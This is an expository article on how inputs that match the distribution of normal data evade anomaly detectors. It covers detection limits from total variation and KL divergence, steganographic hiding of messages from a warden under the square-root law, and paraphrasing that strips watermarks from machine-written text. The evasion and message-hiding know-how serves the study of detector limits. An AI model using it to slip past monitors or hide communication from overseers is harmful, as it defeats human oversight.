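# Evasion of statistical anomaly detectors by inputs that match the distribution of normal data

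## How a detector decides what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what to expect from a sample of ordinary cases, called the normal data, and flags any case that differs enough from them. Banks use such detectors on card payments, network operators on traffic, manufacturers on photographs of their products, and hospitals on scans. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that detectors learn from normal data because labelled examples of anomalies are often unavailable, and the few that exist rarely cover every form an anomaly can take. However, this approach relies on harmful cases looking different from ordinary ones, so someone who wants to evade the detector can try to make a harmful case look ordinary.

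Suppose a bank's detector measures the amount of each card payment, the hour, and the distance between the shop and the cardholder's home. A thief uses a stolen card to buy 60 euros of groceries at a supermarket near the owner's home, at six in the evening. The payment is theft, but all three measurements match the owner's weekly shopping, so the detector passes it even though it is working correctly.

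### From data to flag

A bank builds its detector from data it treats as normal, such as a year of past payments. Nobody has checked every record, and some frauds will have slipped in. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution of the training data as a mixture, $(1-\eta)P^+ + \eta P^-$, where $P^+$ is the distribution of normal behaviour, $P^-$ is that of anomalies, and $\eta$ is the share of the data made up of unnoticed anomalies. As $\eta$ grows, the detector's learned boundary shifts to include anomalies. An attacker can cause this shift deliberately. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists among the weaknesses of anomaly detection that an attacker might teach the system to accept his activities as ordinary.

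A detector judges an input only by its features, so whatever they leave out cannot affect the result. Detectors of AI-written text look for one kind of text rather than for anything unusual, but they depend on their features in the same way. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of these detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as machine-made. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors relied, directly or indirectly, on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had low perplexity, and ChatGPT's rewording raised it, so the essays passed more often after AI had edited them. These figures apply to the detectors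 of 2023. Schnell also cites a study in which Jiang and colleagues built detectors for a single kind of examination essay and reported near-perfect separation, so the weakness lay in using those features on that population, not in the task itself.

From the features the detector computes an anomaly score, a number for how far the input departs from normal data. In the ideal case one would know the probability density $p^+$ of normal behaviour and treat as anomalous every point where it is low:

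$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}.$$

No bank knows $p^+$ for its customers, so practical detectors use a score instead. The score only has to rise as the density falls, because all such scores rank inputs in the same order, even if their formulas look very different.

A threshold turns the score into a decision: the detector flags an input whose score lies above it. The usual way to set it requires no harmful examples at all. The bank scores a set of ordinary payments and picks the value that only a chosen share of them exceed. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of scores among normal inputs and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate that the bank will tolerate, the threshold is

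$$t = F^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives an example of this rule. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector missed 1.69% of the simulated faults. With the threshold moved so that the detector missed 5% of the faults, the false-positive rate fell to 1.42%. These miss rates apply only to the faults in the simulation. The rule fixes the false-positive rate in advance but not the detection rate (the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags), because the detection rate depends on inputs nobody has seen yet.

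A detector's false-positive rate holds only while normal inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the data used to set its threshold. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026), a study of visual inspection with very few calibration images, a threshold meant to give 20% false alarms gave 34.1% when the test images contained random noise. Researchers often report a detector's AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks inputs, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have a badly placed threshold.

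Far more elaborate systems follow the same sequence. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) detect anomalous inputs to an image classifier by computing a statistic from every layer of its neural network. Their method converts these statistics to a common scale, combines them into one score and returns 1 for "anomaly" or 0 for "normal". They again use clean inputs to set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, such as 0.01.

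### The main kinds of score

The oldest multivariate score is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance of an input from the mean of the normal data, scaled by how the data vary:

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies alone and with each other feature. Ruff and colleagues point out that computing this distance is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian, the multivariate bell curve, and computing the likelihood, since the negative log-density of the fitted curve is $d^2/2$ plus a constant. The score therefore captures linear relations between pairs of features but no more complicated structure.

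Kernel density estimation drops the assumption of a bell curve. It places a small hump of width $h$ on each of the $n$ normal data points and adds them up,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x-x_i),$$

and the score is $-\log \hat p(x)$. The estimate can follow clusters and curves, at a price: the number of data points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. Neural networks can estimate densities for data as complex as images, though they often give high likelihood to inputs that are plainly anomalous.

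An autoencoder avoids densities. It is a neural network in two halves: an encoder $e$ compresses the input to a few numbers, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on normal data until it rebuilds them well, and take the squared error of the rebuilt copy as the score:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The compression is essential because a network that could simply copy its input would rebuild everything perfectly, including harmful inputs. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a system for detecting employees who misuse their access. Its models train only on benign activity. The system then runs general-purpose outlier detectors on the reconstruction errors instead of using cut-offs set by hand, which are sensitive to stray values.

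One of those general-purpose detectors, the isolation forest, measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. As Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the algorithm, it draws a random sub-sample of $\psi$ data points, picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value between the smallest and the largest present. It repeats this on both sides until each point stands alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A point far from the others needs few cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts $h(x)$ over many such trees and converts the average to a score:

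$$s(x) = 2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]/c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi) = 2H_{\psi-1} - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi},$$

where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. The constant $c(\psi)$ is a typical depth for that sample size. With 256 points it comes to about 10.2, so an input that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5 and one that takes four scores 0.76. For a single feature there is an exact formula for the average. Applied to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it gives 1.4 cuts for the 10 and 3.4 for the 3.

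All these scores judge one input at a time. A two-sample test compares a whole batch of new inputs with a batch of normal data and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. A common statistic for it is the maximum mean discrepancy, which *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\lVert f\rVert \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[f(Y)].$$

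The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of $f$, over all functions $f$ in a certain family. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, determines the family and makes the discrepancy easy to estimate. Adding the average similarity within each batch and subtracting twice the average similarity between the batches gives an estimate of the discrepancy's square. As with a single input, the decision depends on a threshold. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes a test that rejects the hypothesis of a common distribution when the statistic exceeds a threshold, which typically depends on the sample sizes.

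### Normal data or known attacks

Other detectors use examples of attacks. In what Axelsson calls signature detection, the operator decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable, and the program searches for traces of it. A supervised classifier similarly uses labelled examples to learn a boundary between normal inputs and known harmful ones. Such systems do well on the attacks they have been shown. Ruff and colleagues report that even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection significantly.

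Detectors built from known anomalies do worse on new kinds. Szalai and Horváth write that supervised models tend to overfit to the anomalies in their training set and miss unfamiliar types, and Raghuram and colleagues say the same of detectors trained on particular attacks against image classifiers. Axelsson found that in an evaluation of signature-based systems sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the designers had not seen before.

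To evade a classifier, an attack has to differ from the attacks in the training set, whereas evading a detector built on normal data alone requires resembling that data. The detector therefore has an advantage against new attacks that don't look normal. However, Ruff and colleagues note that several standard methods, including kernel density estimation, implicitly treat anomalies as spread evenly over all possible inputs. That may be a fair guess for a failing bearing or a scratched lens, but an adversary chooses the input and has every reason to choose one where normal data are dense.

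### Two features that move together

How well an anomaly score resists evasion depends partly on whether it is calculated from each feature separately or from the features jointly. For example, two features $x$ and $y$ might be the number of files an employee opens in a day and the number of hours she is logged in, both rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If their correlation is 0.9, then when one is high, the other is nearly always high too.

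Now consider the input $(1.5, -1.5)$. A check on single features at the 99% level accepts anything between $-2.58$ and $2.58$, so both values pass with room to spare; about 13% of normal values lie further from zero than 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance gives another answer. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ the formula reduces to

$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25}{0.19} = 45.$$

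For normal inputs, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99% of them fall below 9.21. Only about one in six billion has a value of 45 or more. The distance is so large here because $x - y$ equals 3. With a correlation of 0.9, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so 3 is nearly seven standard deviations out. The input $(1.5, 1.5)$, whose values have the same magnitudes, has a squared distance of 2.4, which is typical of normal inputs.

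Checking each measurement separately can miss abnormal combinations, a problem long known in industrial quality control. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from a textbook on process monitoring, draws the joint 99% region of two correlated measurements as a tilted ellipse and shows that a point can lie outside it while sitting well within the limits for each measurement. Some modern detectors skip this joint check to run faster. Szalai and Horváth mention one, HBOS, that builds a separate histogram for each feature and assumes the features are independent.

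### Why thresholds are set loosely

A detector can't flag every slight oddity, because harmful events are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. It flags nine of the ten harmful events, along with about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

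Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection with an imagined installation of a few dozen machines that logged a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and a detector that caught everything, 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduced that share to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. If the detector raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would have stopped reacting to them. He reviewed published results for anomaly detectors and found false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

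The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how rare the harmful inputs are. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. Its flags are correct 16% of the time when one essay in a hundred is AI-written, and 95% of the time when half are. Intrusions and frauds are rare, so operators raise the threshold. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), which scores ship tracks, sets its threshold five standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error to keep false positives low. If the errors followed a bell curve, as the paper assumes, fewer than one ordinary track in three million would reach it.

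Every such adjustment gives an attacker a wider range of inputs that pass. With the two correlated features, a false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold on $d^2$ at 9.21. Lowering the rate to one in 100,000 raises the threshold to 23.0 and makes the region of inputs that pass two and a half times as large. The input $(1, -1)$, with a squared distance of 20, is flagged at the first threshold but passes at the second. An evasive input can therefore be atypical, as long as it is less unusual than the most extreme behavior of normal users.

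### What an input can match

An input can look normal in several ways, some much harder to achieve than others. The easiest is to match normal data on each feature that the detector checks separately. The input $(1.5, -1.5)$ does this, but a detector that checks the two features together will flag it.

Matching the detector's score is harder, since the attacker has to know or guess how the features depend on one another. But many different inputs share any given score. Everything inside the ellipse $d^2 \le 9.21$ passes, including inputs that no normal user would produce in that form or that often. The point $(0,0)$ has a squared distance of zero, the lowest possible. A thousand inputs at exactly $(0,0)$ would each pass, although normal inputs have an average squared distance of 2 and almost never have one of exactly zero. Ruff and colleagues call a set of inputs that is anomalous only when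 taken together a group anomaly, and a two-sample test on the batch would easily detect this one. An attacker could spread the inputs out until their scores varied as normal scores do, but the batch would still be detectable if all the inputs were in one half of the ellipse.

The whole distribution is the hardest target, because the process that generates the inputs must match it in every feature and every dependence between features. Some tests are in principle sensitive to any difference. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) states that the maximum mean discrepancy, with a suitable kernel (called characteristic), is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a finite batch, a small difference can still stay below the threshold. If the distributions are identical, their total variation distance, which is the largest gap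 between the probabilities they give to any one event, is zero, and no test on those features can beat guessing. If a thief's payments follow the owner's habits in amount, hour and distance, the bank can still add a fourth feature, such as the kind of shop.

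## The limit on telling two distributions apart

Most imitations match the distribution of normal data only approximately. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of imitations and normal data limits how well any detector can tell them apart. A defender can use this limit to judge whether a better algorithm would help, and an attacker can use it to judge how close an imitation has to be.

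### The best possible detector

Normal data has distribution $P$, with density $p$, and the imitation has distribution $Q$, with density $q$. For example, $P$ might be the standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$, and $Q$ might be $N(0.2,1)$. The feature could be the rescaled number of files an employee opens in a day, with the imitation coming from an intruder on her account whose daily average is 0.2 standard deviations too high.

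If the defender knows both distributions perfectly, the best detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Flagging an input $x$ adds $p(x)$ to the false-positive rate and $q(x)$ to the detection rate, so a defender with a fixed limit on the false-positive rate detects the most by flagging the inputs with the highest ratios first. In the example, $\log\Lambda(x) = 0.2x - 0.02$, which rises with $x$, so the best detector flags everything above some value. Even extreme values are weak evidence. Only about one normal value in 740 exceeds 3, yet a value of 3 is just 1.8 times as likely under the imitation as under normal behaviour.

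Schnell derives the smallest possible average error for the case where normal inputs and imitations are equally common. At each $x$ the best rule picks the more likely source, so its error there comes from the less likely one:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac12\int \min\{p(x),q(x)\}\,dx = \frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

The integral measures the overlap of the two densities, and TV is 1 minus this overlap. In the example, the densities cross at $x = 0.1$. A detector that flags everything above 0.1 catches 54% of the imitations but flags 46% of the normal inputs. The difference between these rates is the TV, 0.08. The average error is 46%, compared with 50% for random guessing. An error of zero would require a TV of 1, meaning that no input could come from both sources.

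### Ceilings on the detection rate and AUROC

No operator would accept a false-positive rate of 46%, so the limit at other thresholds matters more. Since "the detector flags the input" is an event, its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ can differ by at most the TV. At every threshold, therefore,

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this inequality to text written by humans and by machines, though it holds for any two distributions. They point out that a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% needs a TV of at least 0.89.

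The same inequality gives a ceiling on AUROC, which equals the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Write $t$ for the TV and $u$ for the false-positive rate. The curve can't rise above $u+t$, nor above 1, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^{1-t}(u+t)\,du + t = \frac12 + t - \frac{t^2}{2}.$$

An AUROC above 0.9 thus requires a TV of more than 0.55. With a TV below 0.2, AUROC stays under 0.7.

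In the Gaussian example, the ceilings are 0.58 for AUROC and 9% for the detection rate at 1% false positives. The best detector reaches only 0.56 and 1.7%, because its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by the full TV only at the threshold of 0.1, while the AUROC formula assumes that gap over almost the whole curve. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. Their imitation puts a share $t$ of its outputs where normal data never fall, copies the less likely part of the normal data, and never produces the most likely part.

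*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states that a likelihood-ratio detector attains the bound for any two distributions. This is true for the smallest average error, but the Gaussian example shows that it is not true for AUROC.

### What changes with many items

A detector can do better if it sees several items from the same source. For independent items, the best score is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios, which in the Gaussian example depends only on their mean. The mean of $n$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the imitation's shift of 0.2 amounts to $s = 0.2\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the mean. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative standard normal distribution,

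$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\Phi(s/2)-1, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(s/\sqrt2), \qquad \text{detection rate at 1\%} = \Phi(s-2.33).$$

| Independent items | TV | Smallest average error | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 46% | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 31% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 16% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 2% | 0.998 | 95% |

If the imitation matches the distribution of normal data exactly, $s$ is zero for every $n$. However many items the detector pools, TV stays at 0, AUROC stays at 0.5, and the detection rate equals the false-positive rate.

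Chakraborty and colleagues make this argument for text. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the TV between batches of $n$ independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. They put the number of samples needed for an AUROC of $A$ at the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A},$$

where $\delta$ is the TV for a single sample. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of samples. An imitation that follows $N(0.1,1)$ needs 400 items to be as detectable as $N(0.2,1)$ is with 100. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, describe the number as growing exponentially with the overlap, but the formula they quote is this inverse square.

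The inverse square is also a pessimistic case. In the construction by Sadasivan and colleagues, an imitation puts some of its outputs where normal data never fall. If it puts 8% of them there, its TV for one item is 0.08, the same as for the Gaussian imitation, but 28 items are enough to detect it 90% of the time with no false positives. Detecting the Gaussian imitation at that rate takes 326 items, even when 1% false positives are allowed. So the TV for a single item doesn't determine how many items a detector needs.

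Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether longer passages are easier to classify, using news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and machine-written continuations of both. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages grew longer. Paraphrasing the machine text cut performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length. In another test, a simple classifier scored 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs. Under the Gaussian formula, doubling the evidence would only raise 0.73 to 0.81. The researchers had retrained the classifier on pairs, so the larger gain may not come from the extra evidence alone.

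### Why the two results are compatible

Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detecting machine-written text will become harder as language models improve, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that it is nearly always possible. Both papers start from the same inequality. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a single passage as the distributions of human and machine text become more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues keep the distributions fixed and increase the amount of evidence. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, as Schnell also finds.

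In the Gaussian example, how well a defender can tell the two distributions apart depends only on the shift multiplied by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of items. If a better imitator halves the shift, the defender needs four times as many items to detect it equally well. Whether detection gets harder in practice therefore depends on how quickly imitations improve and how much material a defender can collect. A social network operator may have thousands of posts from one account, while a teacher usually has one essay to judge.

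The evidence that better models come closer to human text is limited. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial three-word sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks had a smaller TV. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with web text like its training data. Real text has too many possible sequences to estimate TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell with model size at every sequence length. But merging words into groups can only hide differences, so the true TV may be much larger than these estimates and may not fall as models grow.

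### What the results assume

Pooling 100 items works as well as the table shows only if the items are independent. Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences of a document are correlated. Suppose every pair of items in the Gaussian example has a correlation of 0.1, in both the normal data and the imitation, perhaps because a busy week affects every day in it. A hundred items then carry as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the detection rate at 1% false positives drops from 37% to 4.3%. Adding more items never raises it above 4.5%. The imitator would have to reproduce the correlation too, because a detector could use its absence to tell the imitation from normal data.

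Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples by dividing the samples into independent groups, such as the topics of a long document. The number of samples needed for detection then increases with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence inside it. Detection remains possible when there are many small groups. If all the samples belong to one strongly dependent group, the number needed can grow as fast as the number collected, in which case collecting more never satisfies the requirement.

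The ceilings also apply to a defender who knows both distributions, whereas an anomaly detector has only a sample of normal data and no description of the imitation. A defender who doesn't know whether the intruder will open too many files or too few has to watch for both. Flagging values far from the mean in either direction lowers the detection rate from 1.7% to 1.15% for one item, and from 37% to 28% for 100 items. Errors in estimating the normal distribution would lower both rates further.

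Schnell questions whether normal data has a single distribution. Text from a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an examination and a scientist writing in a second language does not come from one stable source. AI text does not have a single distribution either, because it changes with the model, the prompt and later editing. A general-purpose detector therefore has to distinguish many human distributions from many machine ones, including the closest pair.

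Suppose that different employees' averages range from $-0.3$ to $0.3$ on the file-opening scale. An intruder with an average of 0.2 matches some employee exactly, so a detector that must accept every employee's habits can't catch him on this feature, no matter how many items it checks. A detector fitted to the account's owner can still reach the figures in the table.

Chakraborty and colleagues see human diversity as an advantage for the detector, because the whole human population would be hard for a language model to match. Their argument applies when investigators compare the model's output with that whole population, but an imitator who wants to pass as one plausible person only has to match that person. The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues covers this case, since its human distribution can be that of a single writer or group. They add that if a model's text closely resembles a group's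 writing, a detector must either miss that text or falsely accuse members of the group.

The ceiling also depends on an assumption about computing power, because TV covers every possible event, including events that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore objected that the ceiling sets no real limit for language models. A model chooses its words with a pseudorandom number generator, which can produce only a tiny fraction of the outputs that true randomness would allow, so the TV between its output and human text is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no feasible program could exploit this without the generator's secret starting value. They restrict the events to those that a program can evaluate in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The original ceiling holds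 for such detectors with a negligible correction, so an inexact imitation can evade every practical detector effectively as well as an exact one.

### KL divergence as a budget

TV is awkward to use when planning a long series of imitations, because the TV of a batch cannot be calculated from the TV of one item alone. KL divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, adds up over independent items. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) uses KL divergence to define how well a message is hidden inside something that looks innocent, a practice called steganography. In the standard story, two prisoners exchange letters that a warden reads. The warden acts as an anomaly detector, deciding whether each letter is an ordinary one, called a cover, or contains a hidden message.

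Let $P$ be the distribution of covers and $Q$ that of letters with hidden messages. The KL divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Cachin calls a system $\varepsilon$-secure if this divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The definition limits every possible warden because processing a letter can't increase the divergence, and reaching a verdict is a form of processing. If the warden has a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and misses a share $\beta$ of the hidden messages, then

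$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon.$$

A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner has $\alpha = 0$, so the inequality reduces to $\beta \ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages.

In the Gaussian example, the divergence is 0.029 bits for one item and 2.9 bits for a hundred. For a hundred items and 1% false positives, Cachin's inequality limits the detection rate to 87%, while the best detector achieves 37%. The inequality therefore gives the hider a reliable upper limit on the risk of detection but a poor estimate of it.

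Divergence adds up across items, so detection becomes likely once the total is large, even if each item contributes only a little. By Stein's lemma, the best warden's miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate shrinks roughly like $2^{-nD}$ for a long series of $n$ items, where $D$ is the divergence per item. For repeated items, Cachin divides the total divergence by $n$, so a system can satisfy his definition with a small $\varepsilon$ and still be almost certain to fail over a long enough correspondence.

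Cachin also considers outside information, such as the weather or a news report, that affects what an ordinary letter would contain. The divergence then compares the two distributions given that information. An intruder might open the usual number of files on average, but as many on public holidays as on working days. Those daily counts would match the overall distribution only by accident, and they would fail a comparison that accounts for the calendar.

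### The square-root law

A sender who wants to stay within a fixed budget has to make smaller changes to each item as the number of items grows. For a small change of size $\theta$, the divergence is approximately $c\theta^2$ for some constant $c$. It has no term proportional to $\theta$ because divergence is zero when nothing changes and never falls below zero. With a total budget $B$ spread over $n$ independent items,

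$$n\,c\,\theta^2 \le B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\theta \le \sqrt{\frac{Bn}{c}}.$$

The total change $n\theta$ can therefore grow only as the square root of the number of items. In the Gaussian example, one item with a shift of 0.2 has a TV of 0.08. To keep a batch of 100 items at that TV, the imitator can shift each item by only 0.02, for a total of 2. With 10,000 items, the shift is 0.002 each and the total is 20. As the batch grows, the total increases without limit while the shift per item shrinks towards zero.

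Researchers in steganography call this the square-root law. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes it as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems, whose output differs from real covers. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains how results about many cover objects carry over to a single one and compares the law with experiments on three real hiding methods. If the law holds for digital images, a picture with four times as many pixels can safely hide only about twice as much data.

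The law does not apply if the sender can encode a message in the choice of covers while still drawing them from exactly the right distribution. The divergence per item is then zero, so it does not accumulate, and the hidden amount can grow in proportion to the number of items. Cachin's simplest example assumes that the prisoners ordinarily exchange strings of random bits. Combining a message with a secret random key of equal length produces another string of random bits, so the warden learns nothing from looking at it. But Cachin remarks that no warden would allow prisoners to exchange random strings. The security guarantee holds only for the assumed covers, and real letters and photographs are far harder to model.

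*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* studies covers whose elements depend on their neighbours, and describes perfect systems as unlikely for anything as complex as digital media. Neither the sender nor the warden knows the cover distribution perfectly. This uncertainty also weakens the warden, who can only test for differences from his own estimate of what is normal.

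### Matching normal data while doing harm

In the theorems, $Q$ can be any distribution. A real attacker has to choose one that still achieves something. Let $B$ now stand for the set of inputs that would achieve the attacker's aim, and suppose that a share $b$ of normal inputs fall in it. If every imitation has to succeed, $Q$ puts all its probability on $B$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1-b.$$

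If one normal input in a thousand would achieve the attacker's aim, the inputs of an attacker who always succeeds have a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.999 from normal data. A detector that flags everything in $B$, the set of inputs that achieve the aim, catches all of these attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attacker succeeds only a share $a$ of the time, and a share $b$ of normal inputs is in $B$, the lower limit on TV falls to $a-b$, so an attacker who fails often or tries rarely can match normal data more easily.

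This argument works only if the detector's features show whether an input belongs to $B$. The amount, hour and distance don't show whether a card used for ordinary groceries is stolen, so a thief's purchases can match normal data exactly on those features.

Padding expense claims changes the distribution that an auditor can test. Suppose an employee's honest claims vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 euros, roughly along a bell curve, and the auditor knows their distribution. Adding 4 euros to each claim shifts it by 0.2 standard deviations. Over 100 claims the employee gains 400 euros, and the auditor's best test detects the padding 37% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. If she added only 40 cents to each claim, all 100 together would be no easier to detect than a single claim padded by 4 euros. She would then gain 40 euros in total, and she would gain nothing if she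 matched the honest distribution exactly.

An attacker can also move text closer to normal data without losing much of its content. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on machine-written news passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The passages contained a watermark, a pattern that the generating model leaves by favouring certain words. Repeated paraphrasing by a second language model lowered the watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases a high mark for preserving the content, and accuracy on a separate question-answering test fell from 97% to no lower than 95.5%.

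However, the paraphrased text was still far from the distribution of human writing. In a test with Llama-2-13B, five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for another kind of watermark from 99% to 26%. The detection rate of OpenAI's general classifier for machine-written text fell only from 65% to 52%. Since a detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by no more than the TV, 52% at 1% false positives implies a TV of at least about 0.51, allowing for sampling error. Paraphrasing defeated the watermark detectors by disrupting the pattern they measured, but it left many other differences from human text.

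## Inputs that pass the score without resembling the data

Paraphrased text could pass a watermark detector while remaining far from human writing, because the detector reduced each passage to one number. Other anomaly scores have the same weakness. An attacker only needs an input with an acceptable score, and two distributions can have a total variation distance (TV) of 1 and still produce identical scores, so the limits set by TV don't protect the defender.

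Suppose that normal data have two independent features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that the score is an input's distance $r$ from the centre. An imitator draws $r$ from its distribution in normal data and submits the point $(r,0)$. The second feature is then always zero, which almost never happens in normal data, so the TV between the imitator's inputs and normal data is 1. But their scores have the same distribution, so the detector can do no better than guess.

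In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that every score has undetectable imitations of this kind, provided that different inputs can share a score. Their proof keeps the distribution of scores fixed and changes which inputs produce each score. It applies even if the defender knows the distribution of normal data exactly. A score that checked the second feature would catch the imitator above, but other imitations would pass it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders can compare scores only after specifying which anomalies they want to catch.

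### The densest input may never occur

Low density is the standard definition of an anomaly, but when there are many features, the input with the highest density can be one that never occurs. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the log-density at distance $r$ from the centre is $-r^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at the centre. But $r^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the centre. About 99% of samples lie between 29.8 and 33.4 from the centre, and fewer than one in $10^{68}$ lies within 20.

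The density at the centre is $e^{500}$ times the density at a typical sample, but very little volume lies near the centre. The volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{999}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 31.6. Nearly all samples therefore fall in a thin shell around that distance, called the typical set, which excludes the centre. A detector that flags low densities at a false-positive rate of 1% flags everything more than 33.3 from the centre and gives the centre itself the best possible score.

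### House numbers and photographs

Real images show a similar pattern. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a neural network that computes a density for any image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared the densities (likelihoods) that Glow assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to images of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

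The house numbers had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs. They averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs averaged 3.464, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times higher. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few extreme images did not cause the difference. A detector that flags low likelihoods would do worse than random guessing on this pair of datasets.

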